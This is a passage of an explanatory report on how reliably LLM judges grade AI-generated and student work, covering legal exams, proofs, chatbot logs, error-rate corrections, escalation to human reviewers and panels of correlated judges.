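GPT-5's 0.91 in public law equals the agreement between the course instructor and human assistants who used the same rubric. By the defenders' test, GPT-5 was as good as another human grader. But progress after GPT-5 was uneven, and GPT-5.1 did worse with the rubric and solution than without them. Al Zubaer and colleagues ran every model on its provider's default settings, which may explain some of this variation. A developer who upgrades a judge should therefore retest it before assuming it has improved.

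The public-law figure comes from only 16 student solutions, and Al Zubaer and colleagues call it preliminary. It also doesn't show that GPT-5 tended to grade leniently. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5 graded about 60% of the solutions too high and 10% too low, and 27% were at least two points too high. The kappa was still high because most errors were small compared with the spread of the students' grades.

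Agreement was lower in criminal law, at 0.60. The 71 criminal-law solutions, which students wrote at home over several months, averaged about 6,600 words, compared with 1,500 for the public-law exam. Al Zubaer and colleagues suspect that the length and openness of the task lowered agreement. Agreement between human graders was not reported for these solutions, so it is unclear whether a second expert would have done better than 0.60. GPT-5 came within one point of the expert's grade on 42% of the solutions, the same share as in Hufeld's study, although Hufeld compared each mark with the average of many graders.

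The practical case for such a judge is still strong. About 115,000 law students sit written exams in Germany each year, and qualified graders are scarce. Al Zubaer and colleagues recommend automated grading for practice exams, where a wrong grade does little harm, but say it needs further validation before it is used for grades that count.

### What automated grading saves

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), published in April 2026 by the research organisation RAND, compared the accuracy and cost of five grading methods. It tested them with five models on four sets of texts that experts had scored. The sets were school students' persuasive essays, a small model's answers to biology questions, logs of AI agents trying to order DNA sequences, and responses to harmful requests. Overall, the best method was the simplest, a single prompt containing the experts'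 rubric.

The team then compared GPT-4.1, using that method, with people who had no special expertise. Three administrative assistants graded 47 essays each, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded all 48 biology answers. The team treated the experts' scores as correct. On the essays, GPT-4.1's average error was smaller than the administrative assistants' by 3% of the scale, which is less than a fifth of a point on a six-point scale. On biology, its error was smaller than the research assistants' by 1.5% of the scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dev and colleagues call the human comparison a small pilot and calculate that it was too small to detect a 3% difference reliably.

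The difference in cost was much larger:

| Task | GPT-4.1 | One non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| 47 essays | $0.19, 10 seconds | $300, five hours |
| 48 biology answers | $0.16, 16 seconds | $240, four hours |

The human costs are based on RAND's rate of $60 an hour. GPT-4.1 would still be about 400 times cheaper than human graders paid at the rates of an online crowdwork platform. The estimates leave out the cost of the expert scores, which a developer needs at least once to check whether the judge works.

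Dev and colleagues recommend that evaluators use automated graders to replace or support non-experts. Their results don't support replacing the experts, because the experts' scores defined the right answer. The essay task also left out much of what a careful reviewer does. Graders gave each essay one score for overall effectiveness, and their instructions said that students could rely on their own experience and general knowledge, with no source text needed. GPT-4.1 could therefore match the experts without checking whether an essay's claims were true.

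### A judge that was too strict

The judge in *Beyond Case Law* wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. It was GPT-4o, grading its own answers to the public's questions about Korean fire-safety law against the fire agency's official replies. This is evidence that AI judges are not lenient by nature. If they were, better prompts and newer models might never make them safe.

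The judge caught nearly all of the errors. Two of the study's authors rated the answers independently, with a kappa of 0.88 between them, and found 28% incorrect. The judge caught about 97% of these, a far higher recall than that of most judges in the study by Jain and colleagues. However, it also failed 15% of the answers that people accepted.

Much of this strictness arose because the official replies were often brief, and the judge tended to mark an answer wrong if it gave more specific details than the reply did. The judge also passed some answers that were too general, including one that failed to name a ministry central to the question. Both kinds of error suggest that the judge relied more on comparing answers with the official replies than on legal reasoning.

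### What the successful judges had to work with

In each of these studies, the judge had guidance on what a good answer looked like. BenGER's judge had a model solution and a detailed rubric, as did GPT-5 in its best results on law exams. The fire-safety judge had an official reply of a few sentences to compare with a short answer. For the biology questions, doctoral-level biologists had listed the points that each answer should contain.

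*GradeLegal* shows how much this help matters. In public law, GPT-5's agreement was 0.58 with the minimal prompt, 0.79 with the model solution, 0.85 with the rubric and 0.91 with both. In criminal law, the figures were 0.31, 0.39, 0.56 and 0.60. However, the medical judges in *CLExEval* had both a rubric and a reference answer and still passed many of the answers that experts had failed.

RAND's essays are the main exception, because GPT-4.1 graded them with a general writing rubric and no model answer. They are also more like the speed-limit memo than the other texts are. But a judge that scored the memo the same way would reward a clear argument based on the invented trial.

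Even BenGER's more detailed rubric gives some errors of this kind little weight. Invented legal requirements and contradictory results each lower a score worth 15 points. Misreporting the central facts falls under formal correctness, which is worth 2 points out of 100, though it could also lower the score for reasoning that relies on those facts. Formal correctness was among the criteria on which the judge and the reviewers agreed least. A judge could overlook a misreported fact and still give a total close to the reviewers' average, so passing the replacement test doesn't show that the judge finds such errors.

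The help these judges received also saves work only when many people answer the same question. An examiner can use one model solution to grade hundreds of students, and a benchmark's designers can reuse theirs for every new model. The council needs only one memo about one road. To write a model answer for it, an expert would have to look up the trial, discover that it never took place and work out what the remaining evidence supports, which is most of the work of reviewing the memo by hand.

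## The case for dividing the work between graders and people

Some researchers want to combine the two approaches by having a grader screen every output and people read only a selected part. Of 1,000 memos, reviewers might read the ones the grader flags, the ones where its confidence is low, and a random sample to measure how often it errs. Researchers can also use the reviewers' labels to correct the grader's figures.

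Such a system takes little human labor because people never see most of the memos. It is weakest on memos that the grader passes with confidence, because reviewers read those only if they fall in the random sample.

### Correcting the error rate

A grader that flags 5% of memos hasn't shown that 5% are flawed, because it misses some flawed memos and flags some sound ones. If reviewers have measured both kinds of error, a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests estimates the true rate:

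true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the grader leaves alone. The formula follows from adding up the two sources of flags, which are flawed memos that the grader catches and sound memos that it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this equation for the true rate gives the formula.

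Suppose the grader flags 5% of memos and has a specificity of 0.98 and a recall of 0.22, the recall that Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured for the grader of a food-ordering chatbot. The estimated true rate is (0.05 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.22 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.20, or 15%. In a collection of 1,000 memos, 150 would be flawed, and the grader would flag 33 of them and miss 117. It would also flag 17 of the 850 sound memos, for a total of 50 flags.

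Small changes in the inputs change this estimate a lot. With a specificity of 0.95, false alarms alone would account for all 50 flags and the estimate would be zero, while a specificity of 1 would raise it to 23%. The recall is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues based it on nine recurring problems, of which the grader caught two. Their 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 6% to 55%, and the formula gives a true rate of about 70% at the low end and 6% at the high end.

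The formula can't estimate how many conversations are flawed when the grader flags nothing. In a batch of 100 conversations, the ordering chatbot's grader flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula's numerator is specificity − 1, which is never above zero, so the estimate can't be positive whatever the assumed recall. Measuring recall on that batch doesn't help either. A grader that never flags anything would have a flagged rate of zero even if every conversation were flawed. Its recall is 0 and its specificity is 1, so the formula becomes 0/0. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the method fails whenever a test is exactly as likely to give a positive result for true cases as for the rest.

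Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, turn the formula into a procedure for LLM judges.

1. People label a calibration set, a collection of outputs that the judge also grades.
2. The evaluator compares the two sets of labels to estimate the judge's recall and specificity.
3. The judge grades the full collection, and the evaluator puts its flagged rate into the formula.
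4. The evaluator calculates a confidence interval that allows for chance variation in both the full collection and the calibration set.

The correction adds a little precision when the grader is good, but when the grader is poor it gives a less precise estimate than the reviewers' labels alone. Suppose reviewers read 667 randomly chosen memos and find 100 of them flawed. Their labels alone give an estimate of 15%, plus or minus 2.7 percentage points. The corrected estimate from the weak grader in the example would also be 15%, but its margin would be about 8 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the grader graded an unlimited number of further memos. A grader with a recall of 85% and a specificity of 95%, like Claude Opus 5 in *CheckerBench*, would give a margin of 2.3 points, slightly better than the labels alone.

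The formula's main attraction is that an evaluator might label one calibration set and reuse it for every new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this reuse can fail. In one test, two judges graded answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, the formula's denominator (recall + specificity − 1) was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's, which means the judge could barely tell right from wrong in Gemma 3's answers but did much better with Qwen's. A comparison that used one calibration for both models ranked them in the wrong order, with apparent confidence.

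Judges tend to catch fewer errors in work from stronger models, so recall measured on last year's model may overstate recall on this year's. The corrected error rate would then be too low.

Fiedler had better results with a method called PPI++. It starts from the error rate that reviewers found in their sample, then adjusts it according to how much the share of items the judge flags differs between that sample and the full collection. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is less informative, so a poor judge distorts the estimate less. But the method generally needs new labels from reviewers for each model, so it saves them much less work.

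### Sending uncertain cases to people

A developer can use a corrected error rate to estimate that about 150 memos are flawed, but not to identify which ones. To find them, the developer could have the grader decide the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to people. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a version of this for automated judges that choose the better of two answers.

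1. Collect a few hundred pairs of answers for which people have already stated a preference.
2. Ask the judge about each pair several times, each time showing it a different set of example preferences, to imitate different annotators. The more the imitated annotators agree, the higher the judge's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest agreement with people that is acceptable, such as 85%.
4. Start with a very high confidence threshold and lower it in steps. At each step, calculate how often the judge might disagree with people on the pairs above the threshold, allowing for the limited sample. Stop before this exceeds 15%.
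5. Give each new pair to a cheap judge first. If its confidence is below its threshold, pass the pair to a stronger judge, and leave the pair undecided if no judge is confident enough.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs. With a target of 85% agreement, the cascade of judges decided 63% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, slightly more than the guaranteed 90%. It needed GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of its decisions. In a separate check, people agreed with each other 82% of the time on the pairs that the judges left undecided, compared with 90% on the rest, so the method does send people some of the harder cases.

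The guarantee covers only average agreement with the human majority on the pairs that the judges decide, not agreement on any single pair. It also assumes that new pairs resemble the calibration set. Agreement still met the target when Jung and colleagues calibrated on output from some chatbots and tested on output from others, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the guarantee would hold for a new kind of text.

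Average agreement is the wrong thing to guarantee when errors are rare, because a grader that flags nothing could still meet a 90% target. A developer could instead set a target for the memos the grader passes, for example that at most 1% of them are flawed. To show this with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300 passed memos and find no flawed ones.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, add a web search before human review. Their judge first tries to decide from memory whether an answer to a factual question is correct. If it is uncertain, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the results. If it is still uncertain, it abstains and marks the answer for human review, which Badshah and colleagues did not carry out. With a permitted error rate of 20%, one judge, Qwen3-14B, settled about 45% of one set of trivia questions from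 memory.

The search suits hallucinated premises well because checking them usually requires outside evidence, but it runs only when the judge's confidence is low. A judge that confidently rates the neighbouring town's trial as plausible will accept the speed-limit memo without looking anything up. The guarantee permits a fixed share of accepted verdicts to be wrong, including errors like this one. It holds strictly for thresholds fixed in advance. Choosing the best of many threshold pairs weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for this selection. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) offers similar guarantees, but warns against reading them as certificates of correctness and recommends keeping human oversight where the stakes are high.

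### Panels of judges

Another way to decide which memos people should read is to have several judges grade each memo and to escalate the ones they disagree on. This works if the judges make different mistakes. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one.

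Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise it above about 2.6.

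Models from different developers were hardly more independent than models from the same developer, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the overlap. The panel provided the fewest effective votes, 1.85, when the correct answer was "contradiction", which is a bad sign for finding contradictions by voting. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, and people disagree about them too, but even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes.

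Automated judges overlap most on confident mistakes, which escalation is least likely to catch. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the most confident mistakes of Jev, a cheap classifier that chooses among fixed answers without writing any text. On the same items, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these LLM judges raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the threshold with hindsight. It did save money, since the LLM judges cost at least 16 times as much as Jev.

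One response is to give less weight to judges that tend to agree. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan warn in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that ignoring this tendency can produce confident but incorrect verdicts. An August 2026 Amazon Science article, *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, explains their method with a panel in which eight of ten judges call a passage relevant. If the eight share a blind spot, their votes are closer to one repeated opinion than to eight independent ones.

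The method needs no human labels for training. It starts with a guess about how reliable each judge is and uses the votes to estimate the probability that each item is positive. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate each judge's reliability and how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree beyond what their reliability explains, and repeats the two steps. It models the pairs with an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. The table gives the best accuracy on three tasks with ten judges.

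| Task | Equal votes | Votes weighted by reliability | Similar judges discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage | 80.4% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Quality of summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% |

These large gains conflict with Kohli's results. Kohli tried several ways of weighting the votes, and the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli did not test the Ising model, and the tasks and judges differed, so both results may be right. The Amazon article compares its method with voting but not with the best single judge, which clearly beat Kohli's panel on three of four datasets.

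Weighting the votes can't help much when every judge makes the same mistake, because there is no dissenting vote to give more weight. Disagreement within a panel is still a reasonable sign that a person should look, since Kohli's panel was wrong on 37% of the pairs that split it. Agreement is weaker evidence than you would expect from the number of judges, so the reviewers' sample should also include some of the unanimous passes.

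### Limiting false alarms

People can also waste time on false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the graders that check products at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The graders produced 140,000 flags in six months, and a second LLM judge failed to confirm 94% of them. When a vendor upgraded one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the products had not become worse.

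The company made three changes to its 21 graders, each of which looks for one kind of failure:

- **Repeated runs.** Most graders now run the same judge three to five times on each output and flag it only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process.
- **Choice of judge.** The team picked the model that worked best for each grader.
- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the grader, the new rubric passes anything that is a judgment call, passes a fault that affects only one part of the response, or asks about the response as a whole instead of a checklist.

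On a benchmark of 2,482 artificial cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43. Precision rose from 0.6% to 48.9%, so an analyst would read about two flags to find one real failure, down from about 167. The graders also caught all 570 planted failures in a separate set of severe cases, including some they had missed before.

The improvement can't all be attributed to the repeated runs, because Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the three changes separately. Five graders, including the one for factual accuracy, still use a single run. The team also tuned the graders on the same benchmark, and checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

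Subtle errors would probably fare much worse than the severe ones. Requiring every run to fail an output hardly affects an obvious failure, but it can remove most of the flags on an error that the judge notices only some of the time. If the runs were independent, the chance of a flag would change as follows:

| Chance that one run fails the output | Three runs all fail it | Five runs all fail it |
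|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% |

Runs of the same model are not independent, so the real losses would be smaller. But the planted failures test only the top row, because Rohlfs and colleagues made each one unambiguous and dropped borderline cases. They acknowledge that they did not measure recall on moderate or borderline failures.

The softer rubrics are a more direct problem for grading arguments. MagicSchool's grader for weak or unsupported arguments now passes judgment calls and isolated faults, and its flags fell from 15% of the benchmark to a single case. Most of the lost flags were probably false alarms. But the speed-limit memo is three pages long, and its invented trial takes up only one sentence and its contradiction two. A judge that applied the new rubric literally could detect both faults and still pass the memo.

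A developer who wants to catch more errors and can accept more false alarms can use the opposite rule and flag an output when only a few judges object, as Jain and colleagues did with the feedback on student programs. The better rule depends on what happens after a flag. MagicSchool uses its flags to find recurring faults in products that handle millions of messages a month, so it may get another chance to catch a fault it misses once. Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule would not suit a system that has to stop bad outputs before they reach users. The council needs such a system because it will receive one memo and act on it.

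## Do graders miss the error, or notice it and leave it out of the score?

The speed-limit memo passed its automated grading for two reasons. The judge detected the contradiction between pages one and three but took off only three points for it, and it missed that the trial hadn't taken place. A developer who wants to stop such passes needs to know which failure is more common. If judges describe errors and then pass the output anyway, a rubric that fails any memo with a contradiction would help and would take almost no effort to add. If judges don't detect the errors, a stricter rubric won't help, and the developer needs a stronger judge, a source to check against, or a human reviewer.

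In practice, researchers count an error as noticed when the judge's written output describes it, because they can't directly observe what a language model has detected. They have to read each complaint, because it can be about something other than the error. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on answers that relied on a clause no longer in force. When any complaint counted as a catch, a Gemma model caught 76% of these answers and Qwen 2.5 14B caught 62%. When the complaint had to give the right reason, the figures fell to 24% and 33%. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the scoring program's results matched a human annotator's on only 35 of 50 replies.

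### The ordering agent

Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what happens to a judge's complaints inside a working product, a chatbot that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. The chatbot searches the menu, fills a cart and answers questions, and it should place an order only after the customer confirms it. A test program generated the conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, such as large groups and cancelled orders. Customers typically sent five to nine messages.

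A human analyst read each conversation in full, along with the chatbot's calls to the menu and cart software, and recorded a fault as a pattern only if it recurred across conversations, scenarios or languages. In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, of which the automated system had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the analyst confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate, the automated check that passes or fails each conversation, had passed all 100.

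Judging by the conversation numbers, the first batch seems to be part of the second. If so, the two catches can't have come from the gate, because it failed nothing in the second batch. They may have come from a separate log of low scores.

The system's LLM judge gave each conversation a pass or fail on three criteria: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalization. It could also note a suspected bug. The judge's output did not affect the gate, which failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply, or broke a fixed rule in the test program.

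Zhang and colleagues then examined the logs of 220 conversations. The judge had written a bug note in 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of the notes described problems with confirming an order or the cart's contents. The rubric had no category for these, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". The gate passed all 220 conversations.

An earlier set of 381 conversations shows the same disconnection. The gate failed 121 of them, all because the chatbot had not replied. It passed all 144 conversations in which the chatbot replied and the judge wrote a note about quality.

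These logs show that the pipeline discarded whatever the judge found. Zhang and colleagues go further and call the failure "one of routing, not perception". That conclusion needs evidence that the notes described the defects people had found, but nobody matched the notes to the 23 defects one by one.

A check on the human review also suggests that many of the notes were false alarms. Two annotators independently labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, for a combined total of 16 defective conversations (20%). The judge wrote bug notes in 57% of conversations. If the 80 were typical, at least three-fifths of the notes came from conversations in which neither annotator found a defect. Each annotator overlooked at least one defect that the other caught, but together they would have had to miss most of the defects to explain the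 difference. Connecting the notes to the gate might therefore have blocked many good conversations.

Faults that spread across several messages were the least likely to be caught. Zhang and colleagues rate the chance of a catch as "medium" for a made-up statistic or a reply in the wrong language, both visible in a single message. They rate it as "low" for items that appear in the cart without being ordered, and as almost none for a chatbot that loses track of what "confirm my order" refers to after two questions about caffeine. In another conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the chatbot to confirm anyway. A judge can recognise the danger only by comparing the allergy with the drinks already in the cart.

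The contradiction in the memo is this kind of fault, because each page looks fine on its own. But the ratings are given in words, without counts, and most of the judge's notes were about orders and carts, where faults often span several messages. The low ratings may therefore reflect the gate more than what the judge could detect.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing rubric categories, connecting them to the gate and showing the judge how the cart changes from message to message. They predict that new categories alone would correct the labels but catch few of the faults that span messages. They haven't tested this.

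Nine patterns are also too few for a precise catch rate, and the 23 defects rest on one analyst's review. The test program was weighted toward complicated orders, where the gate is weakest. All three authors work at Lumivate, apparently the company behind the chatbot. That gave them access to logs that outsiders rarely see, but it also means nobody independent has checked the defects. The main finding about the wiring is more secure because it depends on the software's code and logs. It also explains why no statistical correction could fix this gate's error rate.

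### University-level proofs

In the ordering system, the judge's notes and the final decision came from separate programs. Mathematical proofs can be used to test whether a single judge can also describe an error and then score the work too generously. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro, write proofs for 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems in ten fields, from analysis to graph theory.

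Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave each proof one of six scores from 0 to 1. A score of 0.9, for a correct proof with a small oversight, was enough to pass. Seven LLM judges graded the same proofs using the same rubrics, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and the experts revised.

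| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of the experts' fails that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

The average scores were closer together, at 0.795 from the experts, 0.830 from GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.901 from Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 Pro's pass rate of 74.1% was also only 6.4 points above the experts', partly because its errors cancelled out. It passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had failed, or about 12% of all proofs. Given its overall pass rate, it must also have failed about 9% of the proofs that the experts had passed.

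GPT-5.2 Pro identified a fatal flaw in some of its explanations. One problem was to find a function that belongs to the space L^p (the p-th power of its absolute value has a finite integral) but to no space L^q with a different exponent. One model's function also belonged to L^q for every q smaller than p. GPT-5.2 Pro pointed this out and wrote that the proposed adjustment "does not fix the fundamental issue", but still gave the proof 0.5 for partial progress. The experts scored two flawed proofs of the same problem 0 and 0.25.

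GPT-5.2 Pro inflated scores even more for some submissions that contained no proof. When a model had timed out, its submission was just the problem statement and an error message. GPT-5.2 Pro gave some of these 0.25 or 0.5, even though its explanations noted that they contained no mathematical argument.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, a score of 0.5 is still a fail, so a pipeline with a pass mark of 0.9 would have rejected all of them. The generous scores would matter in a pipeline that averages them or uses them to train another model. Second, the judge had to give a score with no other text before a second prompt showed it that score and asked for a justification. GPT-5.2 Pro may have found the flaw only while writing the justification, when it could no longer change the score. If so, asking for the explanation first might fix the problem.

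Gonzalez and colleagues had some judges write a critique before or after the decision. They report that these judges often identified substantial flaws in the critique but still gave a passing or overly generous score. This supports the idea that judges leave noticed errors out of the score, but the paper doesn't report how often this happened or how many of the critiques came before the decision.

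Other explanations do not mention the error at all. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement, and at least one model "proved" it by inventing the false premise that the polynomials in two variables form a principal ideal domain (a type of number system with especially simple structure). The experts gave that proof 0. Nearly every LLM judge gave the false proofs of this statement 0.9, and GPT-5.2 Pro called the argument "mathematically sound and well-structured". No change to the scoring could have caught this error, because the judge did not report it.

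A stricter rubric made little difference overall. When Gonzalez and colleagues told the judges to penalize advanced theorems used without derivation, the share of failed proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick's fell from 74.8% to 72.1%. They conclude that rewording rubrics has limited value. But this rubric targeted advanced theorems, not flaws that the judge had already named. They didn't test a rule that caps the score of any proof with a fatal flaw, which might work better.

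Newer judges still pass bad proofs. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 112 invalid proofs, although it made relatively few reasoning errors in its own.

### Counting the errors that judges noticed

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (Ejaz, Peña and Herbold, 2026) counts how often a judge mentions an error in its explanation but ignores it in its verdict. The researchers altered 4,618 definitions from an international software engineering standard by deleting a phrase or replacing key words in each, then asked six model configurations whether each definition was correct and why.

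The team read 50 of the explanations each configuration gave when it accepted an altered definition. They sorted these into explanations that discussed the fault but excused it and explanations with no sign that the configuration had noticed it.

| Model | Altered definitions accepted | Accepted after noticing the fault (of 50) | Correct definitions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.0% | 62% | 25.4% |
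| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 3.8% | 44% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 10.4% | 40% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 3.9% | 22% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6% | 22% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 20% | 77.8% |

If Opus 4.6 had rejected every altered definition whose fault it noticed, its detection rate would have risen from 63% to about 86%. When the other models wrongly accepted an altered definition, they usually had not noticed the fault.

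Opus 4.6 was also the only model that accepted most of the correct definitions. The others caught nearly all the faults partly because they rejected almost every definition, often for invented reasons. A stricter scoring rule could make Opus 4.6 reject more correct definitions as well. Opus 4.6 was sometimes right to tolerate a fault, since some of the deleted phrases hardly mattered.

It can also be unclear whether a grader noticed an error or missed it. One altered definition described demand paging as moving pages of data out of auxiliary storage, but omitted where they go. Opus 4.6 accepted it and explained that the pages move "into main memory", which is the missing detail. It had supplied that detail from its own knowledge, apparently without treating the omission as a fault. Similarly, if an argument skips a step, a judge may supply the step itself and describe the argument as complete.

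With 50 explanations per model, each percentage could easily be off by more than ten points. One-sentence definitions are also much simpler than a three-page memo.

Research on longer reasoning has found both patterns. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when OpenAI's o4-mini accepted a step that researchers had deliberately broken, its reasoning tended to affirm the step with phrases such as "directly follows", which suggests that it missed the error. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), Mao, Xu and colleagues examined 64 school mathematics solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro and the experts differed by at least two points. They attributed 26 of these disagreements to how severely to penalize an error, which a clearer rubric might fix.

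### One rule or fifty-seven

A judge can also fail to report an error because it is prompted to check too many things at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 exchanges between users and chatbots. Each judge checked every exchange against a simplified version of the 57 rules that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour, first one rule at a time and then all together.

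In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the chatbot replied that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it had only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it had all 57 rules. In its reasoning for the second verdict, it mentioned that the reply might count as medical advice and lacked a safety warning, but concluded that there were no major violations.

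This leniency was widespread. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change in how often the judge found a violation, and nearly all of these changes were decreases. Some of the largest were for rules about style, such as being warm or creative, where a lenient reading may be better. But judges also became more lenient about some of the rules OpenAI ranks highest, including the one about preventing imminent harm.

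Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent when its verdict on the whole list conflicts with its verdicts on the individual rules. For example, it might find a violation when it checks one rule alone but none when it checks the whole list. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10–30% of exchanges when the list had two rules, and on 40–80% when it had all 57.

Part of this rise would happen even if longer lists didn't make judges more lenient, because every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. A judge might wrongly report a violation in 2% of single-rule checks, independently each time. It would then report at least one violation in 4% of faultless replies with two rules and in 68% of faultless replies with 57 rules. If the same judge correctly passed those replies when it saw the whole list, it would count as inconsistent. Nobody had established which replies broke a rule, so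 the inconsistency rate isn't an error rate. The changes on individual rules are better evidence of leniency, though they don't show which verdict was right either.

When the prompt required a verdict on every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always matched the 57 verdicts in the same response, so the violations were not lost in the final step. Instead, the grader judged the individual rule differently when it had the whole list than when it checked that rule alone. In an example on Liao and colleagues' project page, a chatbot told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, checked the relevant rule alone, it reasoned that this advice could encourage illegal behaviour. With the whole list, it described the same advice as "encouraging safe behavior".

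The effect also appears outside rules about chatbot behaviour. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on medical answers when it assessed each criterion alone and when it assessed up to ten together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on about 89% of the criteria, but every verdict matched for only 36% of the answers. Random variation can't explain this, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time.

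Liao and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Prompting.** Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges but increased it for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5.
- **Training.** They rewarded Gemma 4 31B when its verdict on the whole list agreed with its earlier verdicts on separate rules. Its inconsistency rate on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.
- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated process revised the list to make it less ambiguous, adding exemptions and an explicit order of priority. The two best versions made Gemma consistent on 18% and 21% of exchanges where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on about 4% where it had been consistent.

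This kind of training treats the judge's single-rule verdicts as correct, so it would also teach the judge to repeat any false alarms in them. The simplest alternative is to check each criterion in a separate call. *RubricEval* (2026) tested accuracy more directly, using 3,486 quality-controlled judgments of whether a response followed an instruction, and found that judges were more accurate when they assessed one criterion at a time rather than a whole checklist. However, separate calls cost more, and a developer still has to decide how many failed criteria should fail the output.

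### How much of the gap each mechanism explains

The way a product uses its judge's output can account for every error the product misses. The ordering chatbot's gate would have passed the 100 conversations even if a perfect judge had described all 23 defects. But this fault in one system doesn't explain the low recall of judges in research studies, because those studies use the judge's verdict directly.

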